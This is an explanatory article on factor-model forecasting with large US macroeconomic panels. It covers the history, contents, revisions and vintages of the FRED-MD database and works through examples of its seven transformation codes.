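# Forecasting with large macroeconomic panels: factor models, transformation codes and the FRED-MD dataset

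## Why forecasters compress many indicators into a few factors

Macroeconomic forecasters try to predict quantities such as industrial production, employment and consumer prices some months ahead. Statistical agencies, central banks and private surveys publish hundreds of monthly series that might help, such as hours worked, housing permits, new orders, interest rates and stock prices. A table of N such series over T months is called a panel. Many researchers get their panel for the United States from FRED-MD, a free database of more than a hundred series that McCracken and Ng introduced in *FRED-MD* (2015). Most of the series begin in 1959, and McCracken and Ng analysed a panel covering 658 months.

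A factor model reduces a large panel to a handful of estimated series, called factors, that capture the movements many indicators share. The forecaster then uses the factors, rather than all the indicators, as predictors in an ordinary regression, because a few hundred months of data are too few to estimate a hundred or more coefficients well.

### The benchmark, and what each extra predictor costs

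Economists usually judge a forecasting method against an autoregression (AR), which predicts a series from its own recent past and nothing else:

yₜ₊ₕ = a + b₁yₜ + b₂yₜ₋₁ + … + error

Here h is the forecast horizon in months. If the target is industrial production and h is 12, the left side is growth over the coming year and the right side holds the latest monthly growth rates. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, Stock and Watson (2002) allowed zero to six lags and chose the number at each date with the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs better fit against the number of coefficients. Their benchmark therefore never had more than seven coefficients. An AR this small is crude, but it is harder to beat than it looks because so few coefficients can be estimated with little error.

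Adding all the other indicators and running least squares goes wrong because the coefficients are estimated with error. Suppose the target is a linear function of k predictors plus an unforeseeable shock with variance σ². The forecaster has to estimate the coefficients, so the forecast error has two parts. The first is the shock, and the second is the sum of each coefficient's estimation error times the current value of its predictor. The forecaster can reduce only the second part. *Empirical Bayes Forecasts of One Time Series Using Many Predictors* (Knox, Stock and Watson, 2000) calls its expected square the estimation risk.

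With standardised, uncorrelated predictors, each coefficient's error has a variance of about σ²/T. There are k of them, and their contributions add up:

expected squared forecast error ≈ σ²(1 + k/T)

The online textbook chapter *Prediction with Many Regressors and Big Data* has the same formula, for errors of constant variance and future observations from the same population as the past ones. The approximation is good while k is small beside T and too kind after that. For normally distributed predictors the exact penalty is k/(T − k − 1), which explodes as k approaches T. With fifty years of monthly data, T is 600, and the numbers come out like this:

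| Regression | Coefficients | Penalty by k/T | Penalty by k/(T − k − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR with six lags and a constant | 7 | 1% | 1% |
| 126 indicators, current month only | 126 | 21% | 27% |
| 126 indicators, current month and one lag | 252 | 42% | 73% |
| 126 indicators, current month and two lags | 378 | 63% | 171% |
| 126 indicators, current month and five lags | 756 | no unique solution | no unique solution |

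In the second row, the 126 indicators have to remove about a fifth of the error variance that the AR leaves just to break even with it. If they remove a tenth, which would be a useful amount of information, the larger regression forecasts worse than the AR. For a twelve-month target, the required reduction is larger than the table shows. Consecutive observations of yearly growth share eleven of their twelve months, so 600 of them hold far less information than 600 independent draws.

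In standard large-sample theory, estimation risk vanishes because the number of predictors stays fixed while the sample size T grows without limit. Knox and colleagues objected that this does not describe a forecaster with, say, 200 predictors and 500 months of data. They instead let the number of predictors grow in proportion to T, and under that assumption the risk does not vanish.

Carrasco and Rossi (2016) describe two further difficulties in *In-sample Inference and Forecasting in Misspecified Factor Models*. Some predictors are weak or irrelevant, and including them adds sampling noise while improving the forecast little. Most macroeconomic series are also highly correlated with one another, which makes the individual coefficients very imprecise. This imprecision does less harm while the indicators keep moving together, because the errors in the coefficients of two near-identical series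 offset each other. The errors stop offsetting when a strike or a change of definition makes the two series diverge.

*Forecasting with Many Predictors* (Stock and Watson, 2006) describes how time series models traditionally used only a handful of variables, while judgmental forecasters and big structural models used large sets of predictors. But a forecast from a few variables depends on which ones the forecaster picks. An economist who predicts inflation from the strength of the economy could use the unemployment rate, capacity utilisation or the gap between actual and potential GDP, and none is clearly the best.

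The number of coefficients also limits the size of vector autoregressions (VARs), in which every variable depends on lags of all the variables. Stock and Watson (2005), in *Implications of Dynamic Factor Models for VAR Analysis*, recount that Robert Litterman added an exchange rate, the S&P 500 and a commodity price index to an early six-variable VAR because it forecast inflation poorly. Later VARs reached 18 variables. But the number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of variables, so one lag of an 18-variable VAR has 324 coefficients, and one lag of a 126-variable VAR would have 15,876.

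### What the indicators share

A factor model starts from the observation that these series are not 126 separate stories. In a recession output, hours, orders and sales all fall, and unemployment rises. With a single factor, the model for series i in month t is

Xᵢₜ = λᵢFₜ + eᵢₜ

Fₜ is the factor, an unobserved variable that is the same for every series. The loading λᵢ measures how strongly series i responds to the factor. The remainder, eᵢₜ, is the idiosyncratic component, such as measurement error, a strike in one industry, or a warm winter that affects construction. With several factors, the first term becomes a sum of loadings times factors.

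Averaging the series separates the factor from the idiosyncratic components. The average of all N series in a month equals the average loading times the factor, plus the average of the idiosyncratic components. If those components are unrelated to each other, positive and negative ones cancel and their average shrinks towards zero as N grows. The factor doesn't cancel because it is common to every series.

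The effect is large even when each indicator is a poor measure of the factor. Suppose the factor accounts for only a quarter of the variance of each series, with equal loadings. Each series then has a correlation of 0.5 with the factor, but the average of 126 series has a correlation of 0.99. Unlike in the previous table, extra series now improve the estimate of the factor without adding coefficients to the forecasting regression.

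Two conditions matter here. First, the loadings must not cancel. They might in a raw average, because unemployment falls when output rises. Economists therefore use weighted averages, with principal components analysis to derive the weights from the correlations in the panel. Second, the idiosyncratic components must be nearly uncorrelated with one another. If every pair had a correlation of just 0.1, the average in the example would have a correlation of 0.87 with the factor, and adding more series would barely help. Correlation this widespread is really a second factor that the model has missed. Correlation confined to small groups, such as several measures of the money supply, does not cause this problem. Gary Chamberlain and Michael Rothschild's 1983 approximate factor model, developed for asset prices, allows for it.

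Replacing a large panel with a few factors for forecasting requires a stronger assumption than that the series move together. Stock and Watson (2016), in *Factor Models and Structural Vector Autoregressions in Macroeconomics*, show that if the idiosyncratic components are wholly unrelated across series, a forecaster who knows the factors and the target's own history can gain nothing from the rest of the panel. If the components are somewhat related, a few individual series may still help. Compression can also discard information that the target depends on if only three or four series record it.

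In their 2005 paper, Stock and Watson tested the assumption on 132 monthly US series and rejected many of its implications, but almost all of the rejections came from coefficients too small to matter in practice. In their 2016 chapter, they estimated one factor from 58 quarterly series on real activity and compared it with four aggregates excluded from the estimation. The factor accounted for 73% of the variance of four-quarter GDP growth and 92% for employment, with the other two aggregates in between. These results strongly support a common cycle in real activity, but they measure fit within the same quarters and don't establish that the factor can predict the next year.

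### From diffusion indexes to large panels

The idea long predates the computing power needed to use it. In 1946 Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell, of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), defined a business cycle as expansions that occur at about the same time in many activities, followed by "similarly general recessions" (quoted in Doz and Fuleky's survey of dynamic factor models). NBER analysts measured how widespread an expansion or recession was with diffusion indexes, which in their simplest form give the share of series that are rising in a given month. Forecasts from estimated factors are still called "diffusion index forecasts", although a modern factor is a weighted average of the series rather than the share that rose.

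In the 1970s, John Geweke, in a doctoral thesis under Christopher Sims, extended classical factor analysis to time series, so that a factor could affect different indicators with different delays. Sargent and Sims (1977), in *Business Cycle Modeling Without Pretending to Have Too Much A Priori Economic Theory*, applied such a model to a small set of US series. Two factors explained 80% or more of the variance of major variables, including unemployment, industrial production growth and wholesale price inflation. One factor was associated mainly with the real variables and the other with prices.

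For two decades, most of these models had only a handful of series. Economists estimated them by maximum likelihood, which meant specifying every part of the system and searching over all its parameters at once, and the number of parameters rises with the number of series. The exception was a 60-variable model by Danny Quah and Thomas Sargent in 1993.

Stock and Watson (1998) dropped that approach in the working paper *Diffusion Indexes*, which used 224 monthly series to forecast US inflation and industrial production. They computed the factors directly by principal components and then regressed the target on them by least squares. The work was published in 2002 as two articles. The theoretical one, *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*, proves that as N and T both grow, the estimated factors converge to the true ones and the forecast converges to the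 one based on the true factors and coefficients. This holds even when N is larger than T, where least squares on the raw series breaks down. The proof requires every factor to account for a non-negligible share of the panel's average variance, so it does not cover weak factors, which move only a few series or move many only slightly. The other article applied the method to 215 series and found that the factor forecasts generally beat autoregressions and small VARs between 1970 and 1998.

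### How economists score a forecast

A model with enough coefficients can fit the past perfectly, so economists judge forecasts on months not used to fit it. Stock and Watson's 2002 experiment has become the standard design. For the first forecast, made as of January 1970, they used only data from January 1959 up to that month to standardise the series, estimate the factors, choose the number of lags and fit the regression. For a twelve-month forecast, the last usable outcome in that regression is growth over the year to January 1970, paired with predictors from January 1969. They then moved forward one month and repeated every step. By the end of 1998 this gives 336 twelve-month forecasts for each target, but because the forecasts overlap, they cover only about 28 separate years and a few recessions.

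This test is called pseudo-out-of-sample because it uses data from a May 1999 database release, after years of revisions. A forecaster in 1970 would have seen different figures for many of the same months. A real-time test repeats the exercise on vintages, the datasets as they stood at each date. Ben Bernanke and Jean Boivin did both in 2003, using a real-time dataset and a revised version of it, to check whether their results depended on which version they used.

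Neither test removes hindsight from the design. Stock and Watson acknowledged this problem in one of their own benchmarks, a regression on well-known leading indicators. Economists had chosen those indicators partly for their success over the preceding two decades, so the regression's score overstated how well it could have done at the time.

Studies nearly always report forecast accuracy relative to a benchmark, usually an autoregressive (AR) model. Some divide the model's mean squared error (MSE), the average of its squared forecast errors, by the benchmark's. A ratio below one means the model is more accurate than the benchmark. Other studies report the ratio of root mean squared forecast errors (RMSFE), which is the square root of the MSE ratio. The two are easy to confuse. An MSE ratio of 0.88 is an RMSFE ratio of about 0.94, so a 12% reduction in MSE is about a 6% reduction in RMSFE.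 For small gains, the percentage reduction in RMSFE is about half the reduction in MSE.

In Stock and Watson's test, the AR's root mean squared error for twelve-month growth in industrial production was 4.9 percentage points. A model with an MSE ratio of 0.88 would have reduced that to 4.6.

MSE ratios are also noisy. The leading-indicator regression had a ratio of 0.86 for the same target, but with a standard error of 0.27, this is no evidence of an advantage. The ratios are biased against the larger model too. Clark and West observe in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* (2006) that when the small benchmark is the true model, a larger model that contains it should be expected to have the higher MSE, because estimating coefficients whose true value is zero adds noise. An MSE ratio of exactly one therefore suggests that the extra predictors hold some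 information, about enough to offset the noise from estimating their coefficients.

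## What FRED-MD contains and how it is kept up to date

For about twenty years, researchers assembled their own large macroeconomic panels, mostly from commercial databases. FRED-MD is largely a free, regularly updated version of the panels that James Stock and Mark Watson built in that period.

### The panels that came before

Stock and Watson (1994; article version 1996), in *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, collected 76 monthly US series from January 1959 to December 1993. They wanted to know how often the relations between macroeconomic series change, so they needed a sample that represented the relations forecasters care about. A random draw from a big database would have overrepresented industry price deflators and interest rates, which agencies publish in great detail. It would also have missed useful series that researchers construct themselves,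 such as the spread between two interest rates.

They chose the series by judgement instead, following four guidelines. The sample should include the main monthly aggregates, the important leading indicators, and classes of series that behave differently over time. Each series should also keep a consistent definition throughout, or allow a simple adjustment where the definition changes. The January 1959 start, which later panels kept, was the earliest date for many of the series, particularly the money supply measures.

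For their 2002 forecasting experiment, Stock and Watson expanded the list to 215 series in 14 categories. Only 149 of these covered the whole period from 1959 to 1998, forming a balanced panel, meaning one with no gaps. By 2005 Stock and Watson were using 132 series that ended in December 2003. Other economists called this the Stock-Watson dataset and kept extending it. Sydney Ludvigson and Serena Ng updated it to 2007, and later, with Kyle Jurado, they extended it to 2011 and added 147 financial series to measure uncertainty about the economy.

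Government agencies produce most of these data, but researchers usually obtained them through a commercial database, where a subscriber could download over a hundred series. Stock and Watson used Citibase for the 76 series, its successor from DRI/McGraw-Hill for the 215, and Global Insight's database for most of the 132.

### Why the results were hard to replicate

Global Insight's licence prohibited subscribers from redistributing the data, but academic journals increasingly required authors to post the data behind their results. Readers without a subscription often could not rerun a published forecast.

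Even with a subscription, updating the panel took a lot of work. McCracken and Ng describe extending it by 24 months, from the end of 2011 to the end of 2013. They first had to find series that had been renamed. Real monthly consumption was not available ready-made, so they constructed it from monthly spending and quarterly price deflators. They took business loans from FRED, exchange rates from the International Monetary Fund and consumer sentiment from the University of Michigan's survey. They then compared the old and new data over the months that both covered. The housing series now started later, orders and inventories had a new base year, and the exchange rate indices had changed because their trade weights had.

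Each of these steps requires a decision, and published articles rarely have room to record all the decisions. McCracken and Ng concluded that two researchers who start from the same raw data can end up analysing different data. If their forecasts differ in accuracy by a few per cent, nobody can easily tell whether the method or the data is responsible.

### What is in the panel

McCracken, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (the St. Louis Fed), and Ng, of Columbia University, built a replacement with the staff of FRED, the bank's free public database of series from many agencies. FRED-MD is a single spreadsheet file that combines a selection of these series with data FRED lacks. It has a row for each month and a column for each series. The first row holds the transformation codes, which show how to make each series approximately stationary.

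The first version had 134 series in eight groups. The April 2026 file of McCracken and Ng's database has 126, with data from January 1959 to March 2026:

| Group | Series in 2015 | Series in 2026 | Contents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and income | 17 | 16 | 13 industrial production indices, two measures of real personal income, capacity utilisation |
| Labour market | 32 | 31 | Employment by industry, unemployment by duration, initial claims for unemployment benefit, vacancies, hours, hourly earnings |
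| Housing | 10 | 10 | Housing starts and building permits, each for the country and four regions |
| Consumption, orders and inventories | 14 | 10 | Real consumption, retail and wholesale activity, manufacturers' orders, inventories, consumer sentiment |
| Money and credit | 14 | 13 | Money supply, bank reserves, business, property and consumer loans |
| Interest and exchange rates | 22 | 22 | Nine interest rates, eight spreads over the federal funds rate, five exchange rates |
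| Prices | 21 | 20 | Ten consumer price indices, four consumption deflators, producer prices, oil |
| Stock market | 4 | 4 | S&P 500 index, its dividend yield and price-earnings ratio, expected volatility |

A standard factor estimate ignores the group labels and treats every series alike, so a part of the economy with more series has more influence on the estimated factors. Labour market series make up a quarter of the panel. Many series also overlap by construction. Total non-farm employment is the sum of employment in goods-producing and service-providing industries, and all three are in the panel. Three of the consumer price indices are the overall index with one item left out (food, shelter or medical care). The panel therefore holds fewer than 126 independent pieces of information, even before accounting for any common business cycle.

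FRED-MD covers goods more heavily than services. The industrial production indices cover manufacturing, mining and utilities. The three series on working hours and the three on hourly earnings all refer to manufacturing, construction or goods production as a whole, although most Americans work in services. The employment and price series do include services. The housing group measures building activity and has no house prices.

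Of the 126 series, 116 begin in January 1959. Among the others, building permits start in 1960, the trade-weighted dollar index in 1973, and new orders for consumer goods in 1992. Consumer sentiment is quarterly until late 1977. Users who want a balanced panel have to drop series or shorten the sample. McCracken and Ng could get 130 complete series from January 1960 to December 2014 by dropping four from the April 2015 file. Recent months also have gaps, because some agencies publish later than others, and several series have no value for October 2025.

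### Joining old series to new ones

Few economic series stay unchanged for six decades, so a long panel needs splices, which join an older series to a newer one. Stock and Watson's fourth guideline allowed simple additive or multiplicative splices. If an old price series is at $20 in the month of the join and its successor is at $22, just switching from one to the other would create a false 10% rise. A multiplicative splice removes this rise by multiplying all the older values by 1.1, which leaves every earlier growth rate unchanged.

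Oil prices show why this is necessary. FRED had a series for West Texas oil going back to 1946, but it stopped in July 2013. The available successor begins in January 1986. Neither covers the whole period since 1959, so FRED-MD combines them. A bad join would distort more than one month of data, because the recommended transformation for oil prices is the change in their growth rate. A false 10% jump would make the growth rate rise by about ten percentage points in one month and fall by about ten in the next.

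Manufacturers' orders, which matter a great deal in the study of business cycles, were harder because the data change in 1992 from the Standard Industrial Classification (SIC) to the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS). FRED mostly holds the NAICS figures, so McCracken and Ng added older SIC figures from the Census Bureau where they could find them. New orders for durable goods go back to 1959 and those for non-defence capital goods to 1968, but orders for consumer goods have no SIC data. Splicing can align the SIC and NAICS levels in 1992, but the two systems still group factories differently, so growth in "durable goods orders" in 1975 and in 2015 refers to somewhat different sets of industries.

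Nineteen of the original 134 series needed some adjustment, so a researcher cannot rebuild FRED-MD by downloading series from FRED by name. For real manufacturing and trade sales, McCracken and Ng adjusted the older figures for inflation and then for seasonal patterns before joining them to the modern series. Four exchange rates start in 1971 in FRED because most countries had fixed rates before then, and McCracken and Ng filled in the earlier years from the Federal Reserve's historical statistics. The three-month commercial paper rate combines three sources. Most of the adjusted series have an "x" at the end of their names, as in OILPRICEx, to warn users that they differ from the source.

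### How the panel has changed

The St. Louis Fed publishes a new file each month and keeps the old ones. It also keeps a log, the St. Louis Fed's *Changes to FRED-MD*, with 14 entries from August 2015 to April 2024. These are the entries that altered which series the panel holds or what they measure:

| First file affected | Series | Change | Series in panel afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | VXO, an index of expected stock market volatility | Addition | 135 |
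| March 2016 | Four producer price indices | New versions, after the Bureau of Labor Statistics ended the old ones | 135 |
| June 2016 | Seven indices from the Institute for Supply Management (ISM) | Removal at the ISM's request | 128 |
| September 2017 | Help-wanted index, and its ratio to unemployment | New definition | 128 |
| January 2020 | Monetary base | Replacement for a series that had ended | 128 |
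| April 2020 | Trade-weighted dollar index | Splice to a successor | 128 |
| August 2021 | MZM, a broad measure of money | Removal, after the series ended | 127 |
| December 2021 | VXO | Replacement by the better-known VIX | 127 |
| April 2024 | S&P industrials stock index | Removal from all files, old and new | 126 |

The total of 126 matches the April 2026 file, so the log accounts for every change in the number of series since 2015.

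The ISM removal was the largest loss. The ISM surveys purchasing managers each month about production, orders, employment and prices, and publishes the results sooner than most official statistics come out. In June 2016 the St. Louis Fed's *Institute for Supply Management Data To Be Removed from FRED* (2016) announced the deletion of all 22 ISM series from FRED, including the seven in FRED-MD. In McCracken and Ng's original analysis, three of those seven were among the ten series most closely related to the first factor, which mainly tracks output and employment. The first factor can still be estimated without them because many other series measure the same thing, but forecasters lose some of the earliest information about each month.

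The source of FRED-MD's help-wanted index (HWI) has changed. The index originally measured job advertisements in newspapers, and McCracken and Ng warned in 2015 that job-search websites were making it a poorer guide to the labour market. Since September 2017, the column has used the number of non-farm job vacancies from an official survey for months from December 2000 onward, and a revised version of a help-wanted index by the economist Regis Barnichon for earlier months. Two researchers who both report using "HWI from FRED-MD" can therefore have different numbers if one downloaded the data in August 2017 and the other in October.

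Some changes to the panel correct mistakes. Initial unemployment claims were not seasonally adjusted until August 2015, and two of the consumer price indices were not adjusted until April 2017. Errors in a shared dataset affect everyone who uses it, but they are easier to spot and have to be fixed only once, whereas an error in a private panel may never be found.

### Vintages and what they allow

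Each monthly file is a vintage, and the St. Louis Fed's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* web page had vintages from August 1999 to June 2026. With these, a researcher can rerun someone else's study on the exact file it used, and a forecaster can run a real-time test. The page's "current" link always leads to the newest file, which suits a working forecaster but is a poor choice for a published study, because the same code will produce different results a month later.

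The vintages before 2015 predate FRED-MD, so they must be reconstructions of what a forecaster could have seen. A real-time test on FRED-MD vintages can't start before August 1999, whereas a pseudo-out-of-sample test on revised data can start in 1970. The real-time test can therefore include the recessions of 2001, 2007–09 and 2020, but not the high inflation of the 1970s or the deep recession of the early 1980s.

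The St. Louis Fed has also changed old vintages. When it dropped the S&P industrials index in April 2024, it deleted the column from every past file as well. In 2017 it edited four vintages that had lacked the latest Moody's corporate bond yields while the bank negotiated permission to publish them, and filled in the missing values. Adding the yields makes a real-time test slightly too generous, since the original November 2016 file did not contain them, though they were available elsewhere. Both changes are small, but an exact replication may require a saved copy of the file as well as its date.

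### Comparison with the commercial data

Replacing proprietary series with free substitutes might have reduced forecast accuracy. McCracken and Ng checked this by estimating factors from FRED-MD and from two vintages of the Global Insight data, one ending in 2003, which Stock and Watson had used, and one ending in 2011. They put each set of factors into the same forecasting equation, with the same lags, and predicted industrial production, employment, and consumer prices with and without food and energy one, six and twelve months ahead. They ran every forecast for two test periods, 1970 to 2003 and 1990 to 2003.

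The MSE ratios between FRED-MD and the older data all lay between 0.98 and 1.01 with one factor in the equation, and between 0.96 and 1.04 with two. For twelve-month growth in industrial production since 1970, the one-factor forecast from FRED-MD had a root mean squared error of about 4.6 percentage points. A 2% difference in MSE changes that by less than 0.05 percentage points, too little to matter in practice.

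McCracken and Ng compared forecasts from FRED-MD with forecasts from two older datasets, using four targets, three horizons, two periods and two equations, for a total of 96 comparisons. Nine of the differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. If the datasets were equally good, about five would be significant by chance, and more than five would not be surprising because the comparisons overlap so heavily. The differences were small, and McCracken and Ng do not make clear which dataset forecast better. They define the ratio as FRED-MD's error divided by the older data's, so a value below one should mean that FRED-MD did better, but they then write that a value above one means this.

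The factors from FRED-MD and the commercial data are also similar. The first accounts for 15.9% of the variance in FRED-MD and between 14.7% and 15.7% in four vintages of the commercial data. In every case it is most closely related to manufacturing output and employment. The match is weaker from the fifth factor on, where the older vintages also differ from one another.

This is good evidence that the switch to free data did not harm forecasts with one or two factors. It is weaker evidence for methods that pick out individual series, because two panels can share their main factors and still differ in a series that such a method relies on. The test also used the 2015 panel, which still included the ISM surveys that were later removed. McCracken and Ng chose the number of lags using FRED-MD, which could have slightly favoured it in the comparison, but the ratios are so close to one that the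 effect can't have been large.

### What FRED-MD adds, and what it inherits

McCracken and Ng (2021), in *FRED-QD*, call their earlier database, FRED-MD, "not particularly innovative" at some level, since it is a collection of standard series in a spreadsheet. It contains no new forecasting method and hardly any new data beyond some of the splices. It is useful because anyone can get the panel, different studies can use the same one, past versions remain available, and one team of data specialists does the upkeep that each researcher used to do alone. Researchers have since used it to test random forests, large Bayesian vector autoregressions, several kinds of penalised regression and many other methods. If two methods use the same vintage to predict the same target over the same months, any difference in accuracy comes from the methods, not the data. FRED-MD also inspired a Canadian counterpart.

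Stock and Watson chose most of the series in the 1990s, and they deliberately included indicators that economists already regarded as good predictors. The panel therefore reflects hindsight, as their leading-indicator benchmark does, even when a test uses only real-time vintages. The bias is probably smaller in the panel, because more than a hundred series leave less room for selecting only those that had predicted well.

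Because they share a panel, all methods tested on FRED-MD will tend to miss developments that show up mainly in service-sector wages or house prices, so agreement among the methods would be no reassurance. The series in the panel also change over time, so "FRED-MD" without a date does not identify a dataset. Studies from 2015, 2018 and 2025 may have used 134, 128 and 126 series, respectively.

McCracken and Ng call the lack of quarterly data the database's "glaring weakness" because it excludes GDP and its components. They built FRED-QD to fill that gap. It began with 248 quarterly series from 1959 on, in 14 groups, and follows a 200-series panel that Stock and Watson had used to study the recession of 2007–09. The series added to that panel come mainly from the balance sheets of businesses and other organisations outside the household sector. Many of the series in FRED-QD are quarterly averages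 of monthly data. The St. Louis Fed issues a new vintage on the last business day of each month, and the archive starts in May 2018. A new quarter first appears one month after it ends, and later vintages fill in its missing values. For the second quarter of 2019, 41 values were missing from the July file, 18 from the August file and none from the September file. The St. Louis Fed's *Changes to FRED-QD* lists three series removed since then, leaving the 245 that macroforecast's *FRED-QD* documentation counts in the April 2026 file.

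## The seven transformation codes and what each does to a series

The columns of FRED-MD hold raw levels, such as the industrial production index or the number of people employed. Many of these levels grow for decades, so they have no stable average. Two growing series are also highly correlated over sixty years even if they are unrelated, so a factor estimated from raw levels would mostly be a trend. Forecasters therefore first make each series approximately stationary, so that its mean, variance and autocorrelations (its correlations with its own past values) change little over time.

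The number from 1 to 7 at the top of each column is a transformation code (t-code), which identifies the formula McCracken and Ng recommend for that series. The data are raw, so users have to apply the formulas themselves. The St. Louis Fed publishes Matlab code that does this, and anyone who disagrees with a t-code can apply a different one.

### The formulas

In this table, xₜ is the raw value in month t and ln is the natural logarithm. The last column gives the number of series with each code in the April 2026 file.

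| Code | Formula | Description | Series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | xₜ | Level | 11 |
| 2 | xₜ − xₜ₋₁ | First difference | 19 |
| 3 | (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) − (xₜ₋₁ − xₜ₋₂) | Second difference | 0 |
| 4 | ln xₜ | Log | 10 |
| 5 | ln xₜ − ln xₜ₋₁ | First difference of the log | 52 |
| 6 | (ln xₜ − ln xₜ₋₁) − (ln xₜ₋₁ − ln xₜ₋₂) | Second difference of the log | 33 |
| 7 | (xₜ/xₜ₋₁ − 1) − (xₜ₋₁/xₜ₋₂ − 1) | First difference of the percentage change | 1 |

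The first six codes combine two decisions that McCracken and Ng describe in their article on FRED-QD, whether to take logs and how many times to difference the series. Differencing replaces each value with its change from the month before. Economists call a series I(0) if it is stationary without differencing, I(1) if it must be differenced once to become stationary, and I(2) if it must be differenced twice. Codes 1, 2 and 3 apply zero, one and two differences to the level, and codes 4, 5 and 6 do the same to the log. Code 7 is like code 6 but uses ordinary percentage changes instead of logs.

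Logs suit series that grow in proportion to their size. A one-point rise in an index is a 5% increase when the index is at 20 but 1% when it is at 100. If the index keeps growing at similar percentage rates, its monthly changes in points get larger over the decades, so their variance isn't constant. Changes in the log avoid this problem because equal percentage changes give equal changes in the log.

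Interest rates and the unemployment rate are already percentages with no long-run growth to remove, and FRED-MD does not take their logarithms. The spread between two interest rates can be negative, and a negative number has no logarithm.

### What the transformed numbers mean

Each code in use appears below with one of its series. The raw values are illustrative.

| Code | Series | Raw values | Result | Meaning |
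|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ten-year Treasury yield minus the federal funds rate | 1.5 | 1.5 | The spread is 1.5 percentage points |
| 2 | Unemployment rate | 4.2, 4.4 | 0.2 | Unemployment rose by 0.2 percentage points |
| 4 | Housing starts, thousands at an annual rate | 1,400 | 7.24 | A month with a value 0.10 lower has about 10% fewer starts |
| 5 | Industrial production | 100.0, 100.5 | 0.0050 | Output grew by about 0.50% |
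| 6 | Consumer price index (CPI) | 300.0, 300.6, 301.5 | 0.0010 | Monthly inflation rose by about 0.10 percentage points |
| 7 | Nonborrowed reserves, $ billion | 40, 42, 43 | −0.026 | Monthly growth fell by 2.6 percentage points |

For industrial production, the calculation is

ln 100.5 − ln 100.0 = 4.61016 − 4.60517 = 0.00499

Multiplying by 100 gives growth of about 0.50% in the month. The log difference is always below the true percentage change, but the gap is negligible for monthly output growth. The gap matters when a series moves a lot. The Federal Reserve's *Aggregate Reserves of Depository Institutions and the Monetary Base* (2009) shows that banks' total reserves rose from $103 billion in September 2008 to $315 billion in October. That is an increase of 207%, but the log difference is only 1.12, or 112%.

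Code 6 takes one more step. This table follows the price index for four months:

| Month | Index | Monthly inflation (log difference) | Code 6, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300.0 | | |
| 2 | 300.6 | 0.20% | |
| 3 | 301.5 | 0.30% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 302.4 | 0.30% | 0.00 |

Prices are still rising in the fourth month, but code 6 gives zero because inflation has not changed. It would also give zero if inflation held steady at 10% a year. The transformed CPI therefore directly measures changes in inflation, not its level.

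Differencing also magnifies short-lived noise. Suppose a clearance sale lowers a clothing price index by 1% for a single month. The sale appears as −1% and then +1% under code 5, and as −1, +2 and −1 percentage points in successive months under code 6. If the log of a series contains an independent measurement error each month with variance σ², the error has variance 2σ² after code 5 and 6σ² after code 6.

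Some transformations also lose observations. Codes 2 and 5 need the previous month, so they have no value for the first month of a series, while codes 3, 6 and 7 have none for the first two. McCracken and Ng began their sample in January 1960, so their transformed panel started in March. A missing value in the middle of a series also makes the transformed values that depend on it missing. The CPI has no value for October 2025, so under code 6 October, November and December are all missing.

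### Nonborrowed reserves and code 7

Nonborrowed reserves are the only series with code 7. Banks' reserves consist of deposits at the central bank and some of the cash in their vaults. Nonborrowed reserves are total reserves minus what banks have borrowed from the central bank, according to FRED's *Reserves of Depository Institutions* (2024). One would expect this number to be positive, since it seems odd for banks to borrow more reserves than they hold.

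Nonborrowed reserves became negative in 2008. The Federal Reserve had begun to auction loans to banks through its Term Auction Facility, and it added other lending programmes as the financial crisis worsened. To keep these loans from raising total reserves, it reduced its holdings of securities and other assets. The Federal Reserve's *Note on Nonborrowed Reserves* describes the negative figures as an "arithmetic result" of borrowings that exceeded total reserves. They did not mean that banks had run out of reserves.

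Monthly average nonborrowed reserves in the Federal Reserve's release were negative from January to November 2008. They were lowest in October, at −$333.4 billion, when banks had total reserves of $314.9 billion and borrowings of $648.3 billion. In December they were positive again, at $167.7 billion.

Negative numbers have no logarithm, so code 6, which FRED-MD uses for total reserves, would leave nonborrowed reserves without a value for 13 months: the 11 when they were negative and the two after. Some software for applying the codes blanks out the whole series if any value is zero or negative. Code 7 avoids logs and works for any series that is never zero. For small changes in a positive series, it gives almost the same result as code 6.

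But the code 7 values for 2008 make little economic sense:

| Month | Nonborrowed reserves, $ billion | Percentage change | Code 7, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | 27.3 | | |
| January 2008 | −1.6 | −106% | |
| February 2008 | −17.4 | +988% | +1,094 |
| March 2008 | −51.8 | +198% | −790 |

Nonborrowed reserves fell in February, yet the percentage change is positive because dividing one negative number by another gives a positive ratio. The change is also very large because January's figure was close to zero. In December 2008, by contrast, nonborrowed reserves rose by $257 billion and the formula gave a change of −288%. For comparison, the Federal Reserve's historical figures imply code 7 values between about −10 and +9 percentage points for each month from January to November 2007.

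Bank reserves also produce extreme values in the quarterly data. McCracken and Ng found 30 extreme values in the transformed FRED-QD panel. Seventeen of them fell between 2008 and 2010, mostly in bank reserves.

### How the codes run across the panel

The t-codes in McCracken and Ng's April 2026 file follow the groups closely:

| Group | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 4 | Code 5 | Code 6 | Code 7 | Total |
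|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output and income | 0 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Labour market | 2 | 5 | 0 | 21 | 3 | 0 | 31 |
| Housing | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Consumption, orders and inventories | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Money and credit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 13 |
| Interest and exchange rates | 8 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Prices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Stock market | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
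| All | 11 | 19 | 10 | 52 | 33 | 1 | 126 |

Code 5 covers most measures of real activity, including production, real income and employment. It also covers exchange rates and the S&P 500, where it gives the monthly percentage change. The 33 series with code 6 are the 20 price series, ten measures of money and credit, and three of hourly earnings. All of these are prices or amounts in current dollars. The M2 money supply has code 6, but M2 adjusted for inflation has code 5. Retail sales are one exception, since they are in current dollars but have code 5.

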